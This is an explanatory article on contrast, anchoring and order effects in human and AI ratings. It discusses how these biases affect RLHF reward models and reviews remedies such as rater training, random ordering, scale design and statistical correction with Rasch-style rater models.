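Developers now also use AI models as judges, and these judges show order effects too. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three commercial models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those just after an acceptance.

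Up to 3.4 points of that 6.4-point gap could come from arithmetic alone, as with the Olympic divers. But Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that accounts for each proposal's quality, and found that accepting one proposal made all three judges less likely to accept another. Replacing human raters with AI raters is therefore not guaranteed to remove order effects.

### Anchors in search ratings and lists of errors

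In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) studied raters who were much better prepared than typical crowd workers. The raters judged web pages for Microsoft's search engine Bing on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect". They had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and Microsoft regularly audited their work. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

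Thomas and colleagues examined more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 of these judges. When the first label in a session was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect" too. When it was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect".

Part of this pattern may come from differences between judges, since a generous judge will give high labels throughout. But generosity would not explain why the influence of the first label faded during a session. The second label was the most likely to match the first, and matches fell to the level of chance after about ten labels. The pages came in random order, so this is fairly convincing evidence that judges anchored on their own first answer.

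Answering a list of questions can also influence a rater's next answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected ratings of 900 texts, most of them written by language models. One group of workers checked each text for faults such as repetition or factual errors before giving it an overall score. Another group gave only an overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important.

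Almost every type of error was more strongly linked to the overall score in the group that had checked for errors first. Falcon 40B led narrowly among workers who had not seen the list of errors, and MPT 30B among those who had, but both leads were small enough to be chance. Hosking and colleagues call the effect of the list priming, and describe the scores given after the checks as "biased". Those scores may be more accurate, though, if the list reminded workers of faults that matter. The experiment had no independent measure of overall quality to test this.

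Suggestions from AI models can also act as anchors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowd workers who labelled deliberately ambiguous material anchored on a language model's suggestions. Developers who train a model on those labels may be teaching it to match another model's suggestions while believing the labels are independent human judgements.

### When the same person gives a different answer

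Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a settled preference. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and in 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

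Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of requests. This figure may be too high. In a simulation in their appendix, they randomly chose five raters for each request. Compared with drawing from the whole group, drawing only consistent raters changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only inconsistent raters changed it for 11. If the 18.6% adds these together, filtering out inconsistent raters accounts for only the 17 changes, or about 11% of requests.

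It is also unclear whether filtering would improve the verdicts. Consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than inconsistent ones, but nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The study measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with that person's ratings in general. Requests on one theme can differ greatly in harm, so a rater who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones may also look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the effect of filtering on reward models is an open question.

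Choices between two answers can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. With so few people, the true figure could be quite different. Neither paper tested whether the preceding item caused the changes, so they don't show how much of this instability comes from contrast or anchoring.

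A rater's condition might also affect their scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. They propose ways to test this, but have no data from raters. Evidence for a simpler change comes from Thomas and colleagues, who found that Bing's judges gave pages lower scores between 2 and 6 in the morning and higher ones in the early afternoon. Average scores over the day ranged from 3.8 points below normal to 2.7 above it on a 100-point scale. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by only a few points, so testing one at night and the other at lunchtime could make the worse version score higher.

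### A million votes on unchanged models

The largest test so far comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for either answer, a tie, or both being bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models whose versions stayed fixed, so any change in the verdicts on a pair of models had to come from the voters, their requests or the website.

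They found no momentary contrast. Voters who had just seen a stronger model did not judge the next pair more harshly. The website chose the models, so this comparison is close to an experiment. Its result conflicts with that of the Atari trials, possibly because Arena voters write their own requests. Two successive votes may concern a poem and a tax question, whereas the Atari workers watched the same game twice. The German interviewers also showed much less contrast between dissimilar candidates. The Arena test used "both are bad" votes, so it could have missed smaller changes in opinion.

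But over months, the voters became harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17% over the whole period. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Adjusting for the language, difficulty and type of the requests made little difference.

The rise also appeared within individual voters, at 1.9 points a month. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. Later arrivals were also harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier arrivals were on theirs. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as AI models in general improved. In the grant interviews, by contrast, the previous year's candidates had no detectable effect on current ratings.

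Choices between the two answers were far more stable. When voters chose one in 2024, they picked the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no clear trend. This share had fallen during the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes. The voters' ability to tell the models apart therefore seems to have held steady in 2024 while their standard for an acceptable answer rose. But Chen and colleagues used the same votes to work out which model was stronger, so their measure of accuracy was not fully independent.

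A change in raters' standards over time could bias a reward model trained on absolute verdicts. Suppose raters accept an answer from an old model in 2023 and reject an equally good one from a new model in 2024. If the new model uses more headings, the reward model may learn to give answers with headings lower scores. This error would be systematic even if each rater saw the answers in random order.

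### What comparing two answers avoids and keeps

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why comparisons are more stable. It uses only the difference between two scores, so anything that raises or lowers both by the same amount cancels out. Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 5, but the rater has just read an excellent one. If contrast lowers both scores by one mark, they become 5 and 4, and the rater still chooses the first answer. A rater who is harsh, tired or used to better models can also make the right choice, if this affects both scores equally.

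Contrast does not always affect both answers equally. If the first answer closely resembles the brilliant one and the second doesn't, the rater may mark down only the first. A drop of 1.2 marks would take it from 6 to 4.8, below the second answer's 5, and reverse the choice. Comparing answers removes the effect of a change in how raters use the scale, but a change in their impression of one answer can still affect the result.

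When raters compare two options, their choice also depends on which side each option is on. Thomas and colleagues asked 1,000 untrained workers to choose between two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other a green one that made the text hard to read. The green page won 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. In a separate task with experienced judges, being on the left raised a page's share by only about 2%. This bias systematically favours one model if its answers appear on the left more often than the other's.

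A visible suggestion or a colleague's choice can also anchor a comparison, because it favours one answer over the other. So can any quality of an answer that misleads raters. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write in either a confident or a cautious style and checked some of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowd workers found errors in a smaller share of these answers than the researchers did. The gap was 22 percentage points for confident answers but only 5 points for cautious ones.

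Raters' bias toward a confident tone is more likely than most order effects to reach the trained model, although it is neither contrast nor anchoring. The tone is part of the answer, so the reward model can learn to predict that people will like it, whatever order the raters judged the answers in.

Comparison also discards information. If a rater chooses the better of two dangerous medical answers, the developer doesn't learn that both are dangerous. To learn that, the developer has to ask the rater to judge each answer against a fixed standard, and those judgements may again depend on what the rater has seen before.

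## Whether training works on people who rate AI

Developers who need absolute judgements could train raters not to let earlier answers influence them, or use experienced raters. Ramesh and colleagues found contrast effects in ratings of game-playing agents, and write that awareness and experience may weaken such effects. They let each worker take part only once, to rule out learning, so their trials tested neither remedy. The claim therefore depends on the four earlier studies they cite.

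### The four studies behind the claim

The best support for the claim comes from a speed-dating study, *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, in which Bhargava and Fisman (2014) report that the contrast effect weakened only partly as daters gained experience. They do not list awareness among the things that weakened it. The effect was strongest for partners of moderate attractiveness, so people who rate AI answers may be easiest to sway when an answer is of middling quality.

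Hartzmark and Shue found contrast effects in the stock market despite its many professional investors, and the effects did not fade over time. Their estimates were −0.66 for the 1980s, −1.02 for the 1990s, −0.54 for the 2000s and −1.00 after 2010, where a more negative number means stronger contrast. They say that traders who could have profited from the error may not have known about it before the paper circulated. If those traders had known, their trades might have corrected the prices, but other investors would have been as biased as before. Ratings of AI answers cannot be corrected this way, because nobody trades against them.

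Kramer describes Olympic diving judges as highly qualified and experienced, but reports contrast effects in most events. He did not compare more experienced judges with less experienced ones. He assumes the effect would be hard to remove through instruction and training. Ramesh and colleagues cite him for nearly the opposite claim.

The fourth study comes closest to testing a remedy. Yeates and colleagues asked doctors to think about how typical trainees perform, but the doctors' ratings still showed contrast effects. The researchers took the doctors' confidence ratings as a sign that they had little insight into the bias. The study can't show whether more insight would have helped, because it only examined doctors who seemed to lack it.

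So one of the four studies supports a partial benefit from experience. The only support for awareness is a remark about traders and a finding that doctors lacked awareness. The later briefing of German interviewers tested awareness better than any of the four studies, and it brought no clear benefit.

Microsoft's search raters, who rate a computer's output for a living, offer some evidence. Thorough preparation did not stop them from anchoring on their own first label in a session. It may have reduced the anchoring, but the researchers had no untrained raters to compare them with.

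### Training people to choose by a rule

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments on training people who give feedback to AI systems. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The aim was to make people's choices fit the formula that a developer uses to turn them into a reward, not to reduce contrast or anchoring.

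Participants saw pairs of short paths that a vehicle had taken across a grid, and chose the path they preferred from each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula needs a score for each path. The usual score, partial return, is the total number of points the vehicle earns along the path. Another, regret, is the number of points the vehicle loses by not making the best possible moves.

The two measures can rank paths differently. Suppose each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. The vehicle starts six moves from the goal. Path A takes it three moves closer, while path B takes it three moves further away and collects two coins.

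| Path | Partial return | Moves left to the goal | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 3 | 44 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 9 | 40 | 4 |

The formula predicts that people will pick B 88% of the time if they choose by partial return, and A 98% of the time if they choose by regret. A developer who assumes the wrong measure will misread the choices, and might conclude from a preference for A that people dislike coins.

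The researchers taught all participants what each object in the game was worth. Unlike developers who collect opinions on chatbot answers, the researchers therefore knew the correct reward. They could test both whether training changed people's choices and whether a reward learned from those choices made the vehicle perform well in the game.

In the first experiment, one group saw each path's partial return on the screen, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the number they saw, but their choices fitted it significantly better than the control group's did. Developers can't copy this method, because they would need to know the reward already. The experiment shows that people readily follow a number on a screen, but this number was correct, and we can't tell from it how many people would have followed a wrong one.

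The second experiment tested training. Participants learned to calculate one of the two measures, studied a worked example, practised with feedback and then chose between 50 pairs of paths. In a follow-up, participants had the same training but made their choices in a different game, with a spaceship and new point values. In another experiment, the researchers gave no special training and changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

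| What the researchers changed | Measure they aimed for | People in the changed and control groups | Choices fitted the measure better | Learned reward led to better play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
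| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Slightly, perhaps by chance | Yes |

Training can change how people compare two options, at least immediately afterwards. But the groups were small, and the significance tests compared individual choices. Choices by the same person tend to be similar, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest. The researchers also replaced participants who had misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention, and they reworded the question to suit each trained group, which may account for some of the effect.

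The last column deserves even more caution, because the researchers judged it by comparing curves on a graph. People who learned partial return followed it closely in the same game, yet the rewards learned from their choices produced worse play than those learned from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of inferring the reward from such choices. In the new game, people trained on regret followed the measure no better than untrained people, but their choices produced better play. A developer who checked only whether training had changed the raters' choices would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its effect on play in both cases.

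Tiredness may explain why training on regret did not carry over to the new game. People trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than people trained on partial return, which is easier to calculate. Untrained people also chose more by regret than by partial return, so training had less to add. Someone who rates AI answers may go from a poem to a tax question, which differ much more than two grid games do.

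Changing the question takes less effort than training, but it can have unexpected results. The researchers added tunnels that dropped the vehicle at a random place, then asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant shift was towards a different measure, regret.

The two measures are of little use for rating single chatbot answers, since they differ mainly when a system takes a series of steps. The design could be more useful, because researchers could show trained and untrained people a very good or very bad pair of paths before each test pair and see how much it changed their choices. Because the correct reward is known, the experiment would measure both bias and accuracy.

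### Reminding workers of their own opinions

Other researchers have tried reminding crowd workers of their own bias, by which they mean the workers' opinions about a topic. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, studied workers who were detecting bias in text. It measured the workers' own bias by comparing their opinions on a topic with the labels they gave. The same researchers later tried remedies, including reminders, in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019).

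Reminders can more easily help raters correct for their own opinions than for contrast. A worker who strongly supports a new airport, for example, may overlook slanted wording in an article that favours it. Because the worker knows their own opinion and it stays the same from one article to the next, they can work out which articles to reread with more suspicion. The error from contrast changes direction from item to item, and the rater can't observe its size. Evidence that reminders reduce bias from opinions would therefore be weak evidence that they help against contrast.

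### Warning raters about an AI's suggestion

Some raters see an AI's verdict before they give their own. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) notes that such suggestions can trigger cognitive biases in raters. In a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues, described in Dietz's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

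Dietz adds that people rely on the AI more when they are overloaded or short of time. Developers may then give the AI judge people's corrections as examples to learn from. If a reviewer has approved one of the judge's mistakes, the examples will present that mistake as a correct answer.

A developer could warn raters that the AI's suggestions may be wrong. Warnings about anchors have had little effect in laboratory studies, but most of those anchors were arbitrary numbers, whereas an AI's suggestion is usually evidence. Raters should therefore weigh the suggestion according to how often the AI is right, rather than ignore it.

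Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time when working alone, and thinks an answer is safe. The AI calls it unsafe. Suppose also that safe and unsafe answers are equally common, and that the rater and the AI make their mistakes independently. The odds that the answer is safe are then:

odds = (0.8 / 0.2) × (chance the AI is wrong / chance the AI is right)

If the AI is right 70% of the time, the odds are about 1.7 to 1 that the answer is safe, and the rater should not accept the AI's suggestion. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the odds are 0.44 to 1, and the rater should accept it. The warning "the AI can make mistakes" is true in both cases, so it doesn't help the rater decide whether to accept the suggestion. Raters would learn more from the AI's error rate on similar answers, though the developer can only calculate that rate from answers that people have labelled without seeing the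 AI's suggestion.

Even an informative warning could make raters too suspicious. To test whether the warning improves accuracy, a developer would have to count both the correct suggestions that raters reject and the wrong ones they accept.

### Whose standard the raters learn

Training can defeat the purpose of asking people for their judgement. If a developer wants to know which answers people like, and a trainer first teaches the raters which answers deserve high scores, the reward model will learn the trainer's preferences rather than the raters' own.

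Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. This distinction is convincing in a game where the researchers have told everyone what a coin is worth. It is harder to maintain for chatbot answers, because raters don't start with a list of values. A trainer who explains that a blunt answer should beat a tactful one is teaching raters what to value, even if the lesson is officially about how to use the scale.

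For many tasks, though, the aim is to judge answers against a stated standard. A developer with a written policy on medical advice wants to know whether an answer complies with it. A rater who disagrees with the policy may be right, and the developer might want to hear the objection, but it shouldn't affect the compliance score. Examination boards want markers to follow their criteria for the same reason.

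Untrained raters may not give their own unaffected judgement either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them. Some override their own judgement to teach the system the norms they would like it to have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite Buyl and colleagues, who found that raters have a lot of freedom in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often interpret them differently.

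Raters without a clear standard may also form one from the answers they are grading. Dietz describes a 2024 study in which Shankar and colleagues found that people refined their criteria as they graded, and that some criteria depended on the particular answers they saw.

The objection is therefore strong mainly when developers want to learn people's tastes, rather than apply a policy. Even then, they could train raters to resist contrast effects without telling them what to like, by showing them how their scores for the same answer change depending on whether it follows a strong or a weak one.

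Measuring one rater's contrast bias would take many repeated answers, because people's scores also vary for other reasons. Suppose this other variation gives each score a standard deviation of one point, and contrast creates a gap of 0.4 points between two contexts. The rater would have to score about 50 answers twice, once in each context, before the average gap was twice its standard error. A developer could instead combine the results of a whole team, but then raters would learn only about the average bias, which people tend to think describes somebody else.

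### Agreement can hide a shared bias

In a calibration round, raters score the same items, compare their scores and discuss the differences. The usual aim is closer agreement, which is convenient because it can be measured without knowing the correct scores. But raters can also agree more closely because they have started making the same error.

An AI's suggestions can make raters agree more while making them less accurate. Suppose two raters each label answers as safe or unsafe, are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68% of answers. The developer then shows them suggestions from an AI that is right 70% of the time, and each rater accepts the suggestion for a random half of the answers. Their agreement rises to 73% but their accuracy falls to 75%, so a developer who looked only at agreement would think the suggestions had helped.

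Raters who all read the items in the same order can also develop the same error, as the crowd workers who scored translations did. In a calibration round, they may take their agreement on a distorted score as proof that it is correct.

Raters can also disagree without showing any contrast effect. The medical examiners at Keele showed no sign of contrast, but some were far harsher than others. Yeates and colleagues observe in a 2012 Medical Xpress article, *Bias may exist in rating of medical trainees*, that neither rater training nor new rating scales had reduced the variability between examiners. This is a good reason to doubt that training will make raters agree, but it doesn't show whether training reduces contrast.

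## Changing the task or correcting the scores

Warnings and training rely on raters to resist the bias. An organisation can instead change the scale, the order of the items or what raters see, or correct the scores afterwards. Training is worth doing only if it works better than these alternatives or adds to their effect.

### A separate random order for each rater

Giving each rater the items in a separate random order leaves the bias in each score but stops it from favouring particular items. Suppose four markers all read an essay worth 6, and each lowers its score by 0.2 for every extra mark in the previous score.

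| | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Marker 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous score, same order for all | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | |
| Mark for the essay worth 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Previous score, separate orders | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | |
| Mark for the essay worth 6 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |

If all four markers read the essays in the same order, they make the same error and averaging doesn't help. If each reads them in a different order, every mark is still wrong but the average is right. The errors cancel exactly only because each previous score appears once. If each marker's previous score is instead drawn at random from the four, the average of four marks will typically be off by about 0.22, and the average of 16 by about 0.11. The score of an essay read by only one marker will typically be off by 0.45.

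The order of students also has to change from one task to the next. Yeates and colleagues point out that a borderline student in a clinical examination might otherwise follow the same strong students from room to room and lose marks in most rooms. The Keele students did four tasks on each of three days, so an examination like theirs could at least use a new order each day.

Random order also spreads the effects of position among the people being rated. Unkelbach and Memmert describe experiments in which good oral exams got an A 11.5% of the time when they came fifth in a series, but never when they came first. They suggest that judges could wait until the end of the series to give any scores, and preliminary evidence indicates that this removes the effect of position. Waiting is less promising against contrast effects, since the German grant interviewers settled their ratings only after seeing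 everyone and still showed contrast.

They also suggest judging each item as if it were the only one. In one experiment, German football referees decided whether ten fouls deserved a yellow card. Referees who saw the fouls as a series, in the order of a game, gave a card 36.4% of the time, compared with 47.3% for those who judged each foul separately in random order. Experts had chosen the fouls so that about half deserved a card. Judging the fouls separately therefore brought the number of cards closer to what the experts intended, though these figures don't show whether referees gave the cards for the right fouls. Unkelbach and Memmert add that nobody has tested how to get judges to forget that they are working through a series.

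Mixing different kinds of item may reduce contrast effects. In *Specificity in contrast effects*, people guessed whether samples of behaviour, such as definitions of words, came from patients with schizophrenia. Seeing very disturbed or fairly normal samples first strongly affected how they judged new samples of the same kind, but had significantly less effect on how they judged other kinds. A developer could therefore have raters alternate between poems and tax questions.

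### More categories and described scale points

In 1990, Wedell, Parducci and Lane reported that contrast in clinical judgements was weaker when the rating scale had more categories and when its points had descriptions.

Range-frequency theory suggests why both changes might work. People who have only a few categories tend to spread the items across them, so an item's rating depends heavily on its rank. With more categories, rank matters less and the weight on range, w, increases. Descriptions can fix what the top and bottom of the scale mean, so that the range no longer depends on the batch. The table applies this to the three batches of essays from the earlier example, assuming that extra categories raise w from 0.5 to 0.8 and that descriptions fix the range at 2 to 10.

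| True quality of the five essays | Few categories | More categories | More categories and described ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 |

The extra categories reduce the gap between the first two batches from 2.2 marks to 0.9. They don't reduce the error in the third batch, which comes from the narrow range, but the descriptions correct it.

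All of this assumes that context changes only how people use the scale. If a brilliant essay makes the next one seem duller, a better scale will record that impression more accurately without correcting it. The preset standard that failed with student interviewers in 1973 is a reason for caution.

*The effect of number of rating scale categories*, a computer simulation, found that agreement between raters rises until a scale has about seven points and hardly improves after that, even with 100. Replacing a three-point scale with a seven-point one might therefore both reduce contrast effects and improve agreement. Going from seven points to 100 might still reduce contrast effects, but raters who can't reliably tell a 63 from a 67 would be guessing at the difference.

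### Example items before or during rating

Frame-of-reference training uses example performances to teach a standard, often weeks before rating starts. Raters could instead see an example just before they begin, so that they all start from the same context.

*Comparatively salient* (Yeates, 2018) analyses assessors' written comments on three performances from one of the medical experiments. For the two where contrast had affected the scores, assessors commented more often on aspects that differed from the standard of the previous performance. The previous performance therefore seems to have changed what they noticed, and not only how they used the scale. Yeates suggests directing assessors' attention by letting them watch a reference performance immediately beforehand. The study did not test this, and it did not establish whether the shift in attention makes assessments worse or better.

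Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, explored a similar idea with 16 examiners. Each watched a video of either a borderline student, whom a panel had scored 15 out of 27, or a good student, whom it had scored 22. They learned the panel's score and reasons either before or after the video, then scored another student and were interviewed about the experience.

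Examiners who knew the panel's score beforehand watched more passively, and Edwards and colleagues suspect that the score could also act as an anchor. They conclude that examiners should score the example before seeing the panel's score. The examiners thought two or three videos would be enough, ideally watched about a day before the examination. This would give them more time to reflect than Yeates's proposal, but they might also forget more.

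The interviews did not measure bias or accuracy. In an earlier study cited by Edwards and colleagues, Crossingham and colleagues showed anaesthetists a poor, a medium and a good example. Accuracy did not improve, though the examples were less specific to the task. Very good or very poor examples might themselves cause contrast or assimilation. Panels are also fallible. The three panel members first gave the borderline student scores from 14 to 17, on both sides of the pass mark of 16, before agreeing on 15.

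Showing the example repeatedly might work better against contrast. If markers reread a reference essay worth 6 before every new essay, each new essay would have the same immediate predecessor. Markers would still remember the last essay they marked, but if memory faded as fast as in the model of the German interviews, that essay would keep about 30% of its influence. The 1.2-mark gap between following a 9 and following a 3 would then shrink to about 0.4. But markers would have twice as much to read, and most would probably stop reading the reference essay after the tenth time.

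### Keeping other scores out of view

The simplest way to prevent anchoring is to hide the anchor from the rater. An examination board can leave another examiner's mark off the cover sheet, and a developer can hide an AI's suggestion until the rater has submitted a score.

The board can hide a colleague's mark from the second marker and still use it by averaging the two marks later. Suppose each marker working alone makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 mark. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the second marker sees the first mark and moves halfway towards it, the first mark gets three quarters of the weight in the average, and the standard deviation rises to 0.79.

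An organisation can't hide an anchor that is part of the material, such as the first fact in a patient's file. *Procedural Debiasing of Primacy Anchoring Effects in Clinical-Like Judgments* reports two methods that reduced anchoring on a single piece of information when people rated someone's personality. In one, a form of consider-the-opposite, people sorted the information by how much it revealed. In the other, which worked about as well, they took notes on each piece of information before judging. Note-taking is easier to ask for because raters don't need to know what the anchor is or which way it biases their ratings.

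### Estimating how harsh each rater is

Analysts can also correct scores after the rating is over. A rater model estimates the quality of the items and the harshness of the raters together, from all the scores at once. The many-facet Rasch model, which is widely used in educational testing, has this form:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − step(k)

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives an item category k, such as "good", and P(k − 1) is the probability of the category below, such as "fair". Each item has a quality, each rater has a severity, and each criterion has a difficulty, since it may be harder to score well on accuracy than on clarity. The last term measures how hard it is to get from one category to the next.

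Suppose answer A has a quality of 1.0 and answer B has 0.5, with difficulty and step both zero. A harsh rater with a severity of 0.5 scores A, and a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 scores B. If each chooses between "fair" and "good", the harsh rater rates A "good" 62% of the time and the lenient rater rates B "good" 73% of the time, so the raw ratings would favour the worse answer.

The model can correct for one rater being harsher than the other if the two have scored some of the same answers, or are linked by answers they share with other raters. Without such a link, the model can't separate the effect of a harsh rater from that of a poor batch of answers.

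### Why severity alone misses contrast

The model treats each rater's severity as constant, so it can't correct the error from contrast, which changes with every item. A marker might give an essay worth 6 a mark of 5.4 when it follows a 9 and 6.6 when it follows a 3. This marker is neither harsh nor lenient on average, so the model will estimate a severity of about zero and leave both marks as they are.

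To correct them, the analyst has to add the previous score to the model:

expected mark = quality − severity + c × (previous score − average score)

This version uses marks instead of log-odds to keep the arithmetic simple. If the average score is 6 and c is −0.2, contrast lowers the score of a piece of work that deserves a 6 to 5.4 after a 9, and raises it to 6.6 after a 3. Reversing those shifts gives 6.0 both times. But c has to match the marker, because the same correction would double the error of a marker who shows equally strong assimilation.

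Zhao and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the Chinese examination marks. Constant differences between markers accounted for only 1.6% of the variance, or a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the 20-point scale. A model with only a severity term would have corrected these differences but not the assimilation, which could reach 1.8 points in extreme runs.

The effect also differed greatly between markers. When four of the previous nine marks were high instead of one, the next score rose by about 1.5 points for the most susceptible marker and 0.02 for the least. Seven of the 88 markers showed no clear effect. Each past examination a marker had worked on was associated with a reduction in assimilation of about 7% of the average effect. This suggests that experience helps, although the authorities may have invited their better markers back more often.

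Even the extended model can miss some contrast. If a student always follows the same strong candidate, the lost marks look like low ability because they appear in every room. Randomizing the order of candidates is therefore still useful even when an analyst plans to correct the scores.

### Whether correction makes scores more accurate

Zhao and colleagues did not check whether corrected marks would be closer to students' true scores. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, tested this for examiner severity by simulating clinical examinations at two schools, so they knew each student's true score. They simulated each situation 1,000 times. Examiners at both schools scored some of the same videos, so they could be compared using a rater model. The school with stricter examiners also had stronger students, so raw scores at the two schools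 looked alike.

The table shows the results for examinations with 12 tasks, where 80% of examiners scored four videos each.

| Difference in strictness between schools, as a share of the scale | Change in average error after correction | Students whose scores became more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% increase | 49% |
| 5% | 17% decrease | 59% |
| 10% | 44% decrease | 75% |
| 20% | 71% decrease | 92% |

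Correction helped a lot when the schools differed greatly, but made scores slightly worse when they did not, because the model adjusted for random variation as if it were a difference in strictness. With 18 tasks and no real difference, correction increased the error by 42%. Yeates and McCray recommend using corrected scores only when the videos show a difference of about 10% to 20%.

They treated contrast as part of the random error, so their results don't show how well a correction for it would work. Contrast is usually small compared with other errors, which suggests caution, but every score in the data helps to estimate its average size. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 1.79 points had a standard error of only 0.04. An estimate for a single marker is less precise, and their markers gave more than 1,600 scores each on average. A crowd worker who rates 50 answers would provide far too little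 data for a personal correction.

### Correcting the feedback that trains AI

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applied a many-facet Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on a seven-point scale for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. Agreement between raters was poor to moderate, even though the scale defined scores of 1, 4 and 7 for each criterion.

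The model T5 came first in the raw averages. After the correction, two OpenAI models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresented the models, partly because some had harsher raters than others.

That conclusion needs more support. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's scores by about the same amount. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source. Estimates from separate fits may not be on the same scale, which could account for some of the change in ranking. The researchers had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. Raters who read up to 19 summaries of one article seem likely to have compared them, but the model had no term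 for the previous summary, so it could not detect contrast.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave people's choices unchanged but give less weight to those that seem biased. In the Bradley-Terry formula, they multiply the difference between the two scores by a factor, β. When β is close to zero, a choice reveals almost nothing about which answer is better, so it barely changes the reward model. Another language model, acting as a judge, estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a second formula turns this into β:

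β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (t − D)))

Here t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k sets how steeply β falls. If t is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to bring out biases. They simulated the human choices, making three out of four favour the biased answer. A model trained on these choices with a fixed β of 1 gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time. A model trained with the variable β was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

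The gain depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for types it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for those it recognised less than 55% of the time. In these datasets the biased answer is also the wrong one, so a judge that knew the right answers could have produced much the same improvement. Real preferences about style or tone have no answer key, so a judge might give less weight to choices merely because it disagrees with them.

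A model trained on a small dataset of eight biases answered anchoring questions from another dataset correctly 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. But those anchors were part of the questions themselves. The judge's input included the request, the answers and the choice, but not what the rater had read beforehand, so it could not have detected contrast or an anchor from an earlier item.

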